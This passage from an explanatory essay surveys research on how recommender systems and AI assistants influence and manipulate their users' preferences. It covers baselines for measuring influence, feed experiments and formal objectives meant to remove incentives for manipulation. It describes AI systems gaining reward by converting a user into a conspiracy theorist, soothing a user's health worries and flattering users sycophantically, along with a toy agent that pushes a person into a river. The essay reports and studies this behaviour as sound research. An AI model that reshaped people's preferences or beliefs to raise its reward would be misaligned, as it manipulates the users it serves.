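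D also misses changes in belief, because it measures what people like. A feed that misled a reader about the war without changing her taste for war reports would score zero.

### Compared with what?

Showing random items is only one way to represent the absence of the recommender, and the choice can reverse the result of the comparison. Carroll and colleagues also mention posts in reverse chronological order, a competitor's recommender and no platform at all.

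A hypothetical reader joins a news site with a liking of 0.30 for partisan commentary, on a scale from 0 to 1. After three months with the site's ranked feed, her liking is 0.60, and in one week she reads ten such pieces. If her tastes don't change during that week, her D for it is 10 × (0.60 − her liking under the baseline). The company in this example investigates any D above 1.

| Baseline | Her liking under it | D | Investigate? |
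|---|---|---|---|
| Her tastes on joining | 0.30 | 3.0 | Yes |
| Random items | 0.35 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Newest posts from accounts she follows, several of them activists | 0.65 | −0.5 | No |
| A competitor's ranked feed | 0.80 | −2.0 | No |
| No platform | 0.20 | 4.0 | Yes |

The reader and the feed are the same in every row.

Lawyers and researchers have had much the same argument about "amplification", the idea that algorithms spread some posts too widely. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *The Myth of the Algorithm* describes it as extra reach compared with "some other neutral baseline". Stray, Thorburn and Bengani (2022), in *What Will "Amplification" Mean in Court?*, doubt that a neutral baseline exists. A chronological feed rewards accounts that post often and has no defence against spam. On Facebook, somebody would have to decide whether that feed includes posts from groups or posts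 that friends have commented on. On YouTube or Spotify, a list of every new item would be useless. The baseline could also be a textbook algorithm or the platform's previous version, but neither is obviously neutral.

Baselines that sound similar can have different effects. *Joint Effects of Recommender Systems and Network Structure on the Visibility* (2026) compares two feeds without personalized ranking, one reverse-chronological and one limited to followed accounts, and finds that they spread views across posts in clearly different ways. Comparisons with the same baseline can also produce different results at different times. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulates a switch to a chronological feed and finds that it lowers retweeting on average but raises it in about a third of months.

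A competitor's feed is also a poor standard because, if every company in a market drives its users towards the same few tastes, each looks safe compared with the others. Comparing with no platform avoids this problem but requires guessing what the user would have done instead, such as reading a book or watching a partisan television channel.

The user could also set the standard. Carroll and colleagues suggest asking people how much time they would like to spend on Facebook next month, or whether they approve of a change after it has happened. By this standard, a recommender that interested a user in mathematics at her request would not count as manipulative. They add that platforms have a financial interest in ignoring some of these wishes, and that some wishes perhaps should not be granted. Approval after the change has a further weakness, because the feed has already changed the person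 giving it.

None of these baselines carries over easily to a chatbot, because a random reply to a question isn't a meaningful point of comparison. Researchers working on assistants have instead compared them with an AI that does nothing.

### A reason to look closer

The 2022 paper treats a large D as a reason to investigate. It does not claim that every departure from the baseline is manipulation. It describes any list of safe shifts as likely to be incomplete, and accepts that the method will sometimes penalize harmless recommenders.

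This handles the case of the informed reader well, because an investigator would see accurate reports about a war in the feed and stop there. It doesn't help with a polarizing baseline, because a feed that matches the baseline never prompts an investigation.

The answer also covers only half of the proposal, the use of D as a warning, where a person decides what to do about it. When D serves as a penalty in training, the recommender loses reward for every departure, and nobody checks whether the departure was good. A news feed trained this way would learn to avoid getting people interested in foreign affairs unless the extra engagement outweighed the penalty. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues defend the penalty as a hedge. Ordinary training assumes that changes in people's preferences need no penalty, and they think that assumption is worse. They are probably right about a feed that maximizes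 watch time, but their defence gives no reason to use the penalty on a tutor.

### Experiments with real feeds

*Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (Kalra, 2025) describes an experiment run with an Indian platform similar to TikTok. For most of 2023, the platform replaced the personalized feeds of about two million users with something close to a random feed. It gave each of them a random taste profile close to the average for all users, so they saw roughly what an average user would have seen. Kalra analysed some 230,000 active Hindi-language users, about a quarter of whom had the random feed, and focused on abusive posts, especially those attacking Muslims.

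Views of abusive posts fell by 27% on average. They fell by about half, from 38 a month, among the people who had seen the most, but rose from 10 to 13 among those who had seen the fewest. The personalized feed had been filtering out abuse for this second group, and the supposedly natural random feed put some of it back.

Time on the platform fell by 35%. In the 2022 simulation, users had to pick something from every feed, but real users could put the phone down or open another app. Those who had seen the most abusive posts reported spending more time on other platforms afterwards, so their random baseline partly reflected what competing platforms showed them.

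Kalra surveyed more than 8,000 users after the experiment, found no detectable difference in political attitudes between the groups, and could rule out gaps of five percentage points or more. On that evidence, the personalized feed would count as safe, at least for political attitudes, even though it had shown some people twice as much abuse. People with the random feed were 18% more likely to share an abusive post when they saw one. Kalra takes this as a sign that users' tastes were fixed and that they sought out what the feed no longer supplied. An evaluator who inferred tastes from clicks and shares could mistake the higher sharing rate for a growing appetite for abuse.

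Chronological feeds have given conflicting results. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta replaced the ranked feeds of some Facebook and Instagram users with chronological ones. This changed the political content people saw and made them use the platforms less, but had no detectable effect on polarization or political attitudes. One possible reason is that the algorithm still influenced the chronological feed, which, as *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) points out, contained posts that other people had received from the algorithm and passed on.

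Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, found another reason by testing the effects of switching the ranked feed on as well as off. In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks. Some had previously used the ranked feed and others the chronological one.

Switching from the chronological feed to the ranked one moved people's views on policy and current events in a conservative direction by 0.12 standard deviations. People who made this switch were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues Republicans consider important, and 7.4 points less likely to think well of the Ukrainian president, Volodymyr Zelensky. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. Neither switch changed which party people supported or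 how they felt about the two parties.

The ranked feed had led people to follow new accounts, particularly those of conservative activists, and they would still see posts from these accounts in a chronological feed. The researchers found that the chronological feeds of newly switched users would contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched, so the algorithm had altered the chronological feed that served as the baseline. The two groups had also chosen different feeds before the experiment, and although adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not change the result, differences in personality could explain part of it.

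An auditor who switched off the ranked feed for existing users would therefore conclude that it had no political effect, while one who switched it on for newcomers would conclude that it did. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues anticipated this problem. They distinguish between predicting a user's future preferences and estimating what her preferences would be if she had used another recommender from the start, and they built a separate model for the second task. This model has to infer her original preferences from her later behaviour, and it was less accurate than their other models even with simulated users.

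Leaving the platform seems to affect polarization more than switching to a chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment in which people who deactivated Facebook became less polarized. That experiment and the Meta study took place in different years, so the contrast is suggestive at most.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) compared the default rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X with five alternatives, most of them designed to reduce hostility between the parties. For up to six months around the 2024 US election, 9,386 people used a browser extension that either kept the default rankings or applied one of the alternatives. Taken together, the alternatives narrowed the gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other by about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale. That is small, but the gap in the United States has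 taken roughly two and a half years, on average, to widen by that much. The extension worked only on desktop computers, so the effect of changing a whole platform might be larger.

The 1.5-point difference is the same whichever feed is the baseline, but the baseline determines which feed we say caused it. If the baseline is the default rankings, the new feeds changed people's feelings, but if it is one of the new feeds, the default rankings made people more hostile.

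Two of the alternatives each had a statistically significant effect. One added reports from 95 news outlets across the political spectrum and reduced polarization by 0.044 standard deviations. The other moved compassionate and thoughtful posts up the page and insults and moral outrage down, and reduced polarization by 0.042. Someone who objects to a platform managing its users' emotions might accept the first and reject the second, but would have to look at how each feed worked to distinguish them, because their effects were almost equal.

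## Comparison with an AI that does nothing

Another baseline is how the user would have changed if the AI had never acted. Carroll, Foote and colleagues build a general theory on that comparison in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), covering both recommenders and chatbots. They also ask which version of a person should judge the result when an AI changes what that person wants.

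Their opening example is Alice, who has health problems and asks her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that and help her order fast food. The assistant cannot obey both requests. The problem is worse if its developers trained it to maximize her future satisfaction, because it may have learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice then eats badly, without guilt and truly satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her when she made the first request.

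### A user whose standards can change

Reinforcement learning usually treats a task as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for what each action leads to, and a reward function that scores every step. The reward function stays the same throughout. Carroll, Foote and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each frame of mind the user might be in. They call the result a dynamic-reward Markov decision process:

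M = ⟨S, Θ, A, T, R_θ⟩.

S is the set of possible states of the outside world, and A is the set of actions the AI can take. Θ is the set of the user's possible cognitive states. A cognitive state, θ, includes anything that affects how she evaluates the AI's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. R_θ(s, a, s′) is the score she gives, when in state θ, to an action a that takes the world from s to s′. T gives the probabilities of the next world state and the next cognitive state, so one action can change both the world and the standards the user judges it by.

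A user in one cognitive state can also score what the AI would do when she is in another, in the way that a sober person can say what she wants her friends to do when she is drunk. If no single policy is best by the standards of every cognitive state she could reach, the problem is "normatively ambiguous".

To define influence, let π_noop be the policy of always doing nothing, and let ξ^θ be the sequence of the user's cognitive states over time. A policy π influences the user if

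P(ξ^θ | π) ≠ P(ξ^θ | π_noop).

The AI influences the user if it makes any course of her development more or less likely than it would have been with an AI that never acted. An objective creates an incentive to influence the user if every policy that is optimal for that objective influences her.

This definition has no threshold and does not distinguish good changes from bad ones. It covers the maths tutor and the smoking warning as well as the narrowing video feed and the companion that makes its user feel guilty. A tutor influences a pupil even if the pupil would have learned the same thing alone two months later. Side effects count too, which makes the definition broader than the test that looks for a path from decision to reward through the user. A system rewarded only for acting unpredictably would count as having an incentive to influence people if random actions happened to change them.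 Carroll, Foote and colleagues chose this breadth because they doubt that accidental influence is always more innocent than deliberate influence.

The definition is meant to capture influence, not manipulation, so including cases that aren't manipulative is not a flaw. But it leaves the task of separating manipulation from ordinary influence entirely to a later step, when designers choose what the AI should maximize.

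Carroll, Foote and colleagues do not settle whether a change of belief alone should count as a change in the user's standards, though they are inclined to think it should not. If it counts, a rain forecast is influence. Excluding changes of belief would rule out the forecast, but it might also rule out a chatbot that lists real plane crashes to stop someone from flying. The chatbot makes her think flying is more dangerous, but she may still want the same thing as before, which is to arrive alive.

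### Why a long horizon favours influence

The main worked example concerns Bob, who wants his AI system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he were to become a conspiracy theorist. If it shows him some anyway, he becomes one. He then wants it to go on showing them, even if he were to stop believing. If the system does nothing, he returns to his original state. His scores for each step are:

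| | AI does nothing | AI shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he was | +10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | +100 |

Suppose the system maximizes the sum of the scores Bob gives at each step, whatever state he is in at the time. Recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize engagement do roughly this, since each click comes from the user as he is at that moment. The first conspiracy theory subtracts 100 from the sum, because the original Bob still scores it, and each later one adds 100.

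Over H steps, converting Bob therefore earns −100 + 100(H − 1), while leaving him alone earns 10H. With two steps, the totals are 0 and 20, so the system leaves him alone. With three steps they are 100 and 30, and with ten they are 800 and 100. Converting Bob is the best policy for any horizon of three steps or more.

Carroll, Foote and colleagues prove a general version for a simple class of problems, in which the user has two possible cognitive states, nothing happens by chance and the change between states is permanent. If the best average reward per step is higher after the change than without it, a system with a long enough horizon will always do better by changing the user. The system loses reward only once by changing her, so a lasting gain will eventually exceed that loss, however small the gain per step or large the loss.

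A shorter horizon would protect Bob, but it would make the system more likely to use other kinds of influence. For example, clickbait gets a site more clicks today but loses its readers' trust later. A system that plans only one step ahead will choose the clickbait, which a system with a longer horizon can learn to avoid.

Someone might defend the system for converting Bob on the grounds that, by his own scores, he is far happier as a conspiracy theorist. This defence assumes that a point from the old Bob is worth as much as a point from the new one, and that neither scores strategically. If the old Bob knew how the system worked, he could score his conversion at −10,000 to prevent it, and the new Bob could respond by raising his own scores, and so on without end.

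Another example from the same paper is harder to defend. In her original state, a user gives 5 points when the AI does nothing and 0 when it influences her. In her changed state, she gives 25 and 20. In both states, she prefers the AI to do nothing by 5 points. But an AI that maximizes the sum of her scores would still influence her, because she scores everything higher once she has changed.

### The same numbers in another story

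Diana is tired, and her AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or leave her alone. While tired, she rates being left alone +10 and a nudge −100. Once exercise has energized her, she rates a nudge +100 and being left alone −100, and she wants the trainer to keep nudging her even when she is tired.

Diana's case has the same possible states, actions, effects and scores as Bob's, so the two problems are mathematically identical. Yet many people would side with Bob as he was before the change and with Diana as she is after it.

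If those people are right, no rule that uses only the mathematical model can be right about both cases. The model is identical in both and omits what distinguishes them, so the rule must give the same answer. Carroll, Foote and colleagues acknowledge that nudging Diana might be paternalistic, and a reader who thinks the trainer should leave her alone will not be persuaded by this pair. Any other pair with the same model and different verdicts would support the same conclusion.

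The obvious reply is to add the missing information to the model, such as the fact that Bob changed because of false claims and Diana because exercise made her feel better. Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that their argument depends partly on the model leaving things out, but they doubt that designers could include everything relevant in a setting as open-ended as social media. Even if designers could, they would first have to decide that false claims count against a change and exercise doesn't. The test would then rely mostly on that judgement about acceptable means, and only partly on the comparison with doing nothing.

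### Whose judgement counts

The paper compares eight objectives that an AI could maximize, most of which differ in whose scores count. Bob's case shows some of their weaknesses, and a case adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows others. In it, a man named Derek has the greatest ambition of being a poet, even though it wouldn't make him happy. If left alone, he never pursues it. An AI could motivate him to become a poet, but he would then dislike the life and wish the AI had not encouraged him.

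| Objective | Whose scores count | Bob | Derek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The user at each moment | Convert him | Leave him alone |
| Final reward | The user at the end, looking back | Convert him | Push him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | The user at the start | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Natural-shifts reward | The user as he would have been without the AI | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
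| Constrained real-time reward | The user at each moment, with influence forbidden | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |
| Myopic reward | The user now, for the next step only | Leave him alone | Push him into poetry |
| Privileged reward | One cognitive state that the designers consider correct | Depends on their choice | Depends on their choice |
| Unambiguous desirability | Every version of the user the AI could bring about | Leave him alone | Leave him alone |

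Final reward constrains the AI least, because it judges the outcome only by the preferences the person has after the AI has changed him. The system earns reward for converting Bob even if it has just one step. Carroll, Foote and colleagues say this resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, in which people read a whole reply before they rate it. Initial reward has the opposite fault of preserving whatever views the person started with. If Bob had started as a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one, and would convert him back if he changed his mind. Privileged reward works well if the designers choose the right cognitive state, but most of the difficulty is in choosing it.

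Natural-shifts reward is an attempt to avoid both faults. Its formula is

max_π E[ Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | π_noop) · R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) ].

The score at each step is averaged over the cognitive states the user might have been in by then without the AI, weighted by how likely each state was. Without the AI, Bob would never have become a conspiracy theorist, so every conspiracy theory loses the system 100 points, and converting him would not raise its score. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues used a similar idea in their recommender study, with random items instead of inaction as the baseline.

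But the formula only determines who judges the AI's actions, and doesn't limit how far those actions may change the user. Without the AI, Derek would have kept his ambition, so that version of him keeps awarding points for poetry even while the real Derek is miserable. The formula also undervalues improvements that only the AI could bring about. If a pupil would have gone on finding maths pointless without a tutor, the formula would still use that bored pupil's scores for her lessons after she had come to enjoy them.

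Constrained real-time reward deals with Derek's problem by forbidding all influence. The AI chooses the policy that maximizes the user's scores at each moment, but only from policies for which P(ξ^θ | π) = P(ξ^θ | π_noop). In most of the paper's examples, the only policy that meets this condition is to do nothing. The rule might still leave plenty for an assistant that books train tickets to do, but it would leave almost nothing for a tutor.

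It is also not always clear what doing nothing means. A news feed has to show something, so in the clickbait example Carroll, Foote and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, because a site that ranks posts by upvotes would show it by default. They admit this is somewhat arbitrary, and add that designers should be even more careful about influence where inaction is especially hard to define.

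#### Every version of the user must agree

Unambiguous desirability is the paper's own proposal for allowing some influence without deciding in advance which kinds are legitimate. Let EU_θ(π) be the expected total score of policy π if a user in cognitive state θ judges every step of it. The policy passes if

EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every θ in Θ.

Every version of the user that the AI could bring about must therefore consider the policy at least as good as inaction. Several policies may pass this test, so the full rule, which the paper calls ParetoUD, also rules out any policy if another passing policy is better according to at least one version of the user and no worse according to the others.

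Comparing an AI with one that does nothing can permit a great deal of influence. Taylor, for example, cannot decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an AI could persuade them to do either. Taylor would prefer whichever career they ended up in, but every version of Taylor thinks that staying undecided is the worst outcome, so the comparison allows the AI to push them into either career.

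Over three steps, the original Bob gives −300 to constant conspiracy theories and +30 to inaction, while the converted Bob gives them +300 and −300. The original Bob's objection is enough to block the policy. Tired Diana's objection blocks the personal trainer in the same way, so the rule cannot protect Bob without also blocking help that Diana might later be glad of.

The tutor is likely to fail as well, because the rule gives a veto to every version of the user that the AI could produce, including versions it would never try to produce. If a tutor could make a pupil hate mathematics, the version of the pupil who hates mathematics must also approve of the lessons. A more persuasive system can produce more versions of its user, so it may need approval from more of them before it can do anything useful.

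The rule also doesn't depend on how the AI persuades anyone. If the AI made Taylor feel guilty until they chose teaching, the policy would still pass as long as every version of Taylor preferred the outcome to being stuck. Most people would call that manipulation, even if Taylor was better off for it. Unambiguous desirability is a cautious standard for deciding which influence is beneficial, but as a definition of manipulation it would include some influence that isn't manipulative and miss some that is.

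Carroll, Foote and colleagues acknowledge that the rule often permits only inaction. They suggest that if no useful policy can satisfy the rule, developers should consider whether to build the system at all. Otherwise, somebody has to judge which changes are acceptable and risk being wrong.

### Asking the user

Perhaps the user should judge whether a change is welcome or manipulative. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, argue that comparing causes and effects cannot distinguish the two, because some people like how a recommender changes them and others don't. Making the distinction requires information about users' meta-preferences, their preferences about their own preferences.

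Someone may enjoy a film and wish she didn't, or dislike exercise and wish she liked it. One of the two authors dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them, because he feels he is missing out. A recommender that gave him a taste for mushrooms would help him, while one that kept him away from them could leave him stuck with a preference he doesn't want. People also generally welcome changes in themselves that come from their own learning and experience, and object when someone else changes them without permission.

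Meta-preferences could distinguish Diana's case from Bob's. Diana may want to become someone who exercises, while Bob does not want to become a conspiracy theorist. The dynamic-reward model cannot directly represent such wishes, because its users score the AI's actions and not changes in their own cognitive state. Carroll, Foote and colleagues call this a limitation and suggest letting users score those changes too.

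#### Before the change

Ashton and Franklin propose that a recommender predict how an item would change a user and ask for permission before showing it. They compare this to film classification, which warns viewers about a film's content so that they can avoid films likely to upset them. The recommender could also show users what it has inferred about them. If it inferred from someone's viewing that he liked 1970s musicals, he could say whether he did or whether the viewing was an anomaly.

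Asking first would also make the influence less covert. In their 2023 paper, Carroll and colleagues point out that people cannot consent to influence they don't know about. But the recommender would have to predict the change accurately, and few people would want to answer a question before every video. Companies also tend to prefer watching users to asking them. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), a paper by Franklin, Ashton and two colleagues, recommender systems have largely stopped using people's stated ratings because these are worse at predicting what users will do.

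A general instruction given once would be less tiresome. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026), 18% of respondents opposed AI that pushes a position and tries to influence its users. Some wanted AI to leave decisions to them, and others worried about bias, though they disagreed about which way AI is biased. They probably did not mean to rule out weather forecasts, but an assistant that took "do not influence me" literally could not give one. The other 82% did not raise this objection, but that does not mean they consented to being influenced.

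Such general wishes may at least be stable. *PRISM-X* (2026) showed 530 people their own descriptions of how an AI should behave, written about 22 months earlier, and 92% agreed that the descriptions still represented their preferences. Seeing their own words again may have encouraged them to agree. Someone can also have settled views on how an AI should behave without knowing how she would like her own tastes to develop.

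#### After the change

The alternative is to ask people afterwards. Carroll, Foote and colleagues discuss a proposal by L. A. Paul and Cass Sunstein for judging nudges, which are attempts to steer people's choices without forcing them. Under this proposal, a nudge is legitimate if the people it affected judge afterwards that it made them better off. The converted Bob would approve of his conversion, so it would pass.

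The philosopher Richard Pettigrew objects that a nudge may have manipulated people into approving of it. He proposes that they must approve both before and after the nudge. Unambiguous desirability extends this idea to long series of actions and to versions of the user who never exist. Pettigrew's standard is less strict than it may sound, because he asks for an overall judgement, which can give weight to what a person values at other times. Tired Diana might therefore say that she doesn't feel like getting a nudge but thinks, all things considered, that she should get one.

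Users can also approve of an AI for the wrong qualities. In an experiment in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic AI, a neutral one and a challenging one, then chose the one they most wanted to keep talking to. The sycophantic AI was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it were especially likely to say that it understood them best, but no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice. They had all tried the alternatives, so ignorance of other styles cannot explain the result.

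Longer use can change the preferences people judge by. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) assigned people to talk to an AI for 28 days about personal matters, non-personal matters or whatever they liked. Before and after, participants said whether they would rather discuss personal issues with a human or an AI. In the non-personal group, the share who preferred a human barely changed, from 83.1% to 81.6%. Adjusted for initial preferences, the odds of preferring an AI at the end were about three times as high in the personal group as in the non-personal group, and 2.25 times as high in the open-ended group.

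The conversations therefore influenced people, at least compared with a month of talking to an AI about other things. The figures are not enough to tell whether this was manipulation. People may have discovered that the AI was helpful or got used to a listener who asked nothing of them. If the researchers had asked them on the last day whether the change was good, the conversations would have helped shape their answers.

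Asking beforehand avoids this problem only once. When someone uses a chatbot every day, each later request for consent follows conversations that may already have influenced the answer. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could change people's meta-preferences first and then change their preferences with permission. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary ones. For example, a new fast-food restaurant may change what someone wants for lunch but not her wish to be healthy. But they do not know how hard it would be for a recommender to change meta-preferences. Asking people what they want their meta-preferences to be would not help, because a system could influence that answer too.

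### A budget for influence

Limiting how much a system may change its user would also limit how much approval it can produce. Kanwal and Tran (2026) include such a limit in a wider proposal in *Constructive Alignment*. They expect that the rule requiring every version of the user to agree would call for inaction in many real situations, and they regard influence as natural and unavoidable. Their AI would try to improve a person's well-being under several constraints, including that she should not look back on the whole process with too much regret. On its own, that constraint has the same weakness as Paul and Sunstein's test.

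The budget compares the AI's policy π with a baseline policy π₀. At each step t, the difference between them is

Δ(t) = d( E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t] ),

where θ_t now stands for the person's preferences and d measures the distance between her average preferences under the two policies. The differences must add up to no more than a budget B, and no single one may exceed δ_max. The system can therefore change someone only so far and so fast.

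For education, Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline instead of inaction, so an AI tutor could have the usual effects of teaching without using up its budget. This is a sensible way to protect the maths tutor, but it works because somebody has already decided that human tutoring is an acceptable influence.

Like other measures of change, a budget ignores how the system caused the change, so an inspiring tutor could use up more of it than a companion app that makes people feel guilty for leaving. Because the budget compares averages, it would also miss the influence of a system that was equally likely to push a user to the far left or the far right, if her average position did not move. The definition from Carroll, Foote and colleagues would detect this influence because it compares the probabilities of every possible course of events.

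Kanwal and Tran's constraint on beliefs better separates some of the test cases. It requires that factual errors in the beliefs behind a person's preferences not be expected to grow. An accurate rain forecast would pass. The chatbot that lists real plane crashes would fail if it left someone overestimating the danger of flying, even though each of its statements was true. Applying the constraint requires evidence about the actual risk, but no guess about how the person would have developed without the chatbot. It would probably not catch the companion's appeals to guilt, which need not create false beliefs.

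Kanwal and Tran leave open the size of the budget, the measure of distance and the choice of baseline, and say that each involves value judgements. They also concede that a baseline of no intervention is not enough when someone's preferences already reflect addiction, discrimination or violence. A smoker whom nobody tries to influence may keep wanting cigarettes for years. Measured against that baseline, a warning that made her want to quit would use some of the budget, while a chatbot that encouraged her to keep smoking might use none.

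## Ruling out reward earned by changing the user's preferences

Another approach lets a system change its user's preferences but gives it no reward that comes from the change, whereas baselines and budgets measure how far the system changes its user. A recommender trained this way would be rewarded for clicks it gets by finding articles that suit a reader's tastes, but not for clicks that depend on changing those tastes first.

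*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) gives the most precise version of this idea. It starts from a causal influence diagram, the kind of graph that Kasirzadeh and Evans drew for a news feed, and blocks some of the routes from the system's decisions to its reward. The system can still change the user along a blocked route, but it has no incentive to. A penalty on change, by contrast, gives the system an incentive to keep its users as they are.

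### Delicate states

Farquhar and colleagues call the protected part of the world *delicate state*. It is *subtle*, meaning it is hard to specify a reward for, and *manipulable*, meaning deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do harm. A person's political beliefs might be an example. Few designers would want to specify which beliefs a news feed should produce, and a feed that changed people's beliefs to earn reward could do a lot of damage.

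Political beliefs are subtle because there may be no ranking of them that a designer could ethically build into a system. Other states are subtle for more practical reasons. Designers may not trust themselves to describe what they want, or the system may be able to tamper with the mechanism that rewards it. The law may forbid rewarding influence on the state, as with a share price, where that influence would be market manipulation. Designers may also deliberately leave a state out of the reward to keep roles separate, much as a judge applies the law without regard to the political consequences.

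A feed that earns a point per click can gain by making people partisan, even if its reward leaves out political beliefs. The graphical test identifies this as an instrumental control incentive, a concept from *Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021).

Removing that incentive keeps people safe only if the state is also *stable*, meaning that side effects are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues compare a state that is both manipulable and stable to a puzzle box, which opens easily if someone presses the right spots but stays shut if they fumble with it or use it as a mallet.

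They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them in many directions. This argument seems weaker for a feed that pushes in one direction for months. In the experiment on X by Gauthier and colleagues, switching to the ranked feed changed people's political views. If the change was only a side effect of showing engaging posts, political views are less stable than this method requires.

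### Scoring an action as if the user had not changed

The method relies on a hypothetical that combines parts of two courses of events. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020) illustrate it in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour* with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, which would affect test results partly by changing attendance. One can isolate the effect through attendance by asking what the results would be if the lecture stayed offline but attendance were what it would have been online. One can isolate the rest of the effect by supposing that the lecture went online but attendance stayed at its offline level.

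Farquhar and colleagues do the second kind of calculation with the delicate state in the place of attendance. Let Z be the delicate state, S the rest of the world, which they call robust state, and a the action the system is considering. Normally a affects both S and Z, and the reward may depend on both. The new score takes four steps:

1. Choose a default action, ā.
2. Work out how the delicate state would develop after ā, and call the result Z_ā.
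3. Work out the total reward from a, letting the robust state respond to a but making the delicate state follow Z_ā.
4. Subtract the total reward from ā itself.

The result is the *path-specific objective*:

SE_{G′}(a, ā; U, ε) = U(a, π, Z_ā; ε) − U(ā, π, Z_ā; ε).

U is the total reward, π is the policy the system expects to follow at later steps, and ε stands for everything left to chance. G′ is the original diagram without the arrows that run from the system's actions, or from the robust state, into later delicate states. SE_{G′} is the effect on the reward of replacing ā with a when that effect can spread only along the arrows in G′. The last term is the same for every action, so dropping it does not change which action scores best.

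The system's choice of a cannot alter Z_ā, so the system gains nothing by trying to change the delicate state. The arrows out of the delicate state remain, so the system can still consider what a user likes.

A reader's comment on *Counterfactual control incentives* (Armstrong and Gorman, 2021) illustrates how this affects a recommender. A feed suggests five posts in turn, and the visitor leaves the first time she doesn't click. She has a 50% chance of clicking on each cat post and a 40% chance of clicking on the first panda post. If she clicks on that one, she becomes so fond of pandas that she will click on every later panda post.

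Five panda posts therefore bring 0.4 × 5 = 2 clicks on average, while five cat posts bring 0.97, so a feed that maximizes clicks will show her pandas. If the calculation keeps her opinion of pandas fixed at its starting point, her chance of clicking stays at 40% for each panda post. The five then bring only 0.66 clicks, and the feed shows her cats.

### Pushing someone into a river

Farquhar and colleagues test the objective on a simple example. An agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path takes so much time that it earns only 1 point. The short path would earn 10, but a person is standing in the way. The agent can push the person into a river, which earns nothing in itself but opens the short path.

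An ordinary agent barges, then takes the short path, and earns 10 in total. Now suppose the person's position is delicate and the calculation holds it at "on the path". Barging earns 0, and so does trying the short path afterwards, because the person is still on the path in the calculation. The long path earns 1, so the agent takes it.

The paper checks whether this result is right by adding a penalty of 11 for barging. Designers could easily write such a penalty here, but not for something like political beliefs. With the penalty, the ordinary agent's policy scores −1 and the other agent's policy still scores 1.

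The paper also gives the agent a 10% chance of acting at random at each step. The agent then sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident, and takes the short path because it is now open. Its average reward rises to 1.43, or 0.9 after the penalty. Farquhar and colleagues say that this flexibility is often what we want. But the agent has no reason to help the person out of the water, and it gets more reward as a result of its own accident.

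A recommender could do the same with its users. Under Kasirzadeh and Evans's definition of exploiting user tampering, a music service failed just for following a listener's new liking for jazz. It passes here because it only responds to a change that has already happened. That seems right for jazz, but a feed that accidentally radicalized someone could then serve her extremist videos and also pass.

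### A recommender with nothing to gain from drift

Farquhar and colleagues then tested the objective in Krueger and colleagues' simulated news site, with 10 types of user and 10 types of article. Users became more likely to return after clicking, and more interested in the topics the site showed them. As before, population-based training favoured recommenders that made their audience more predictable.

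The researchers treated users' preferences as delicate but not their loyalty, reasoning that a site may try to win people back with good service but should not try to change their tastes. They removed the benefits of changed preferences from the score that decided which recommenders to copy. They tried three defaults. The first kept preferences at their starting point, the second used the preferences users would have developed under random recommendations, and the third assumed that each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at every step.

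Across 100 random seeds, all three versions slowed the drift in preferences with little loss of accuracy and no appreciable effect on loyalty. The version based on random recommendations did slightly better than the others. None increased training time by more than 15%. Krueger and colleagues' remedy, moving recommenders between copies of the environment, looked better at first because it slowed learning. But it eventually made the recommenders more accurate, and preferences then drifted further.

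Preferences still drifted under the new objective, and even random recommendations caused some drift. The simulated users came to like whatever they saw, so any feed would change their preferences, which were not stable in the paper's terms. An accurate feed changed them faster because it showed the same topics more often.

The experiment therefore supports the narrow conclusion that selection for changed tastes caused part of the drift, and that the objective removed that part. The rest of the drift came from good predictions, and any change to the incentives that removed it would make the recommender worse.

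### Harm without an incentive

The criterion ignores side effects, so it permits a lot of ordinary influence. A weather assistant rewarded for accuracy can change users' beliefs with its forecasts without violating it. But the criterion also permits harmful side effects. Farquhar and colleagues describe a user who would be radicalized by the content she finds most interesting. A feed could show her that content purely because it interests her now, and still radicalize her.

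Armstrong and Gorman found a related problem in an earlier proposal by Carey and colleagues, in which a system chooses posts by predicting what a user would have clicked on if her opinions had not changed. They imagine a mobile game with two equally good swords, one much flashier and more expensive. An AI chooses each new player's opponent. If a new player loses to a skilled player with the flashy sword, she will overrate the sword and buy it.

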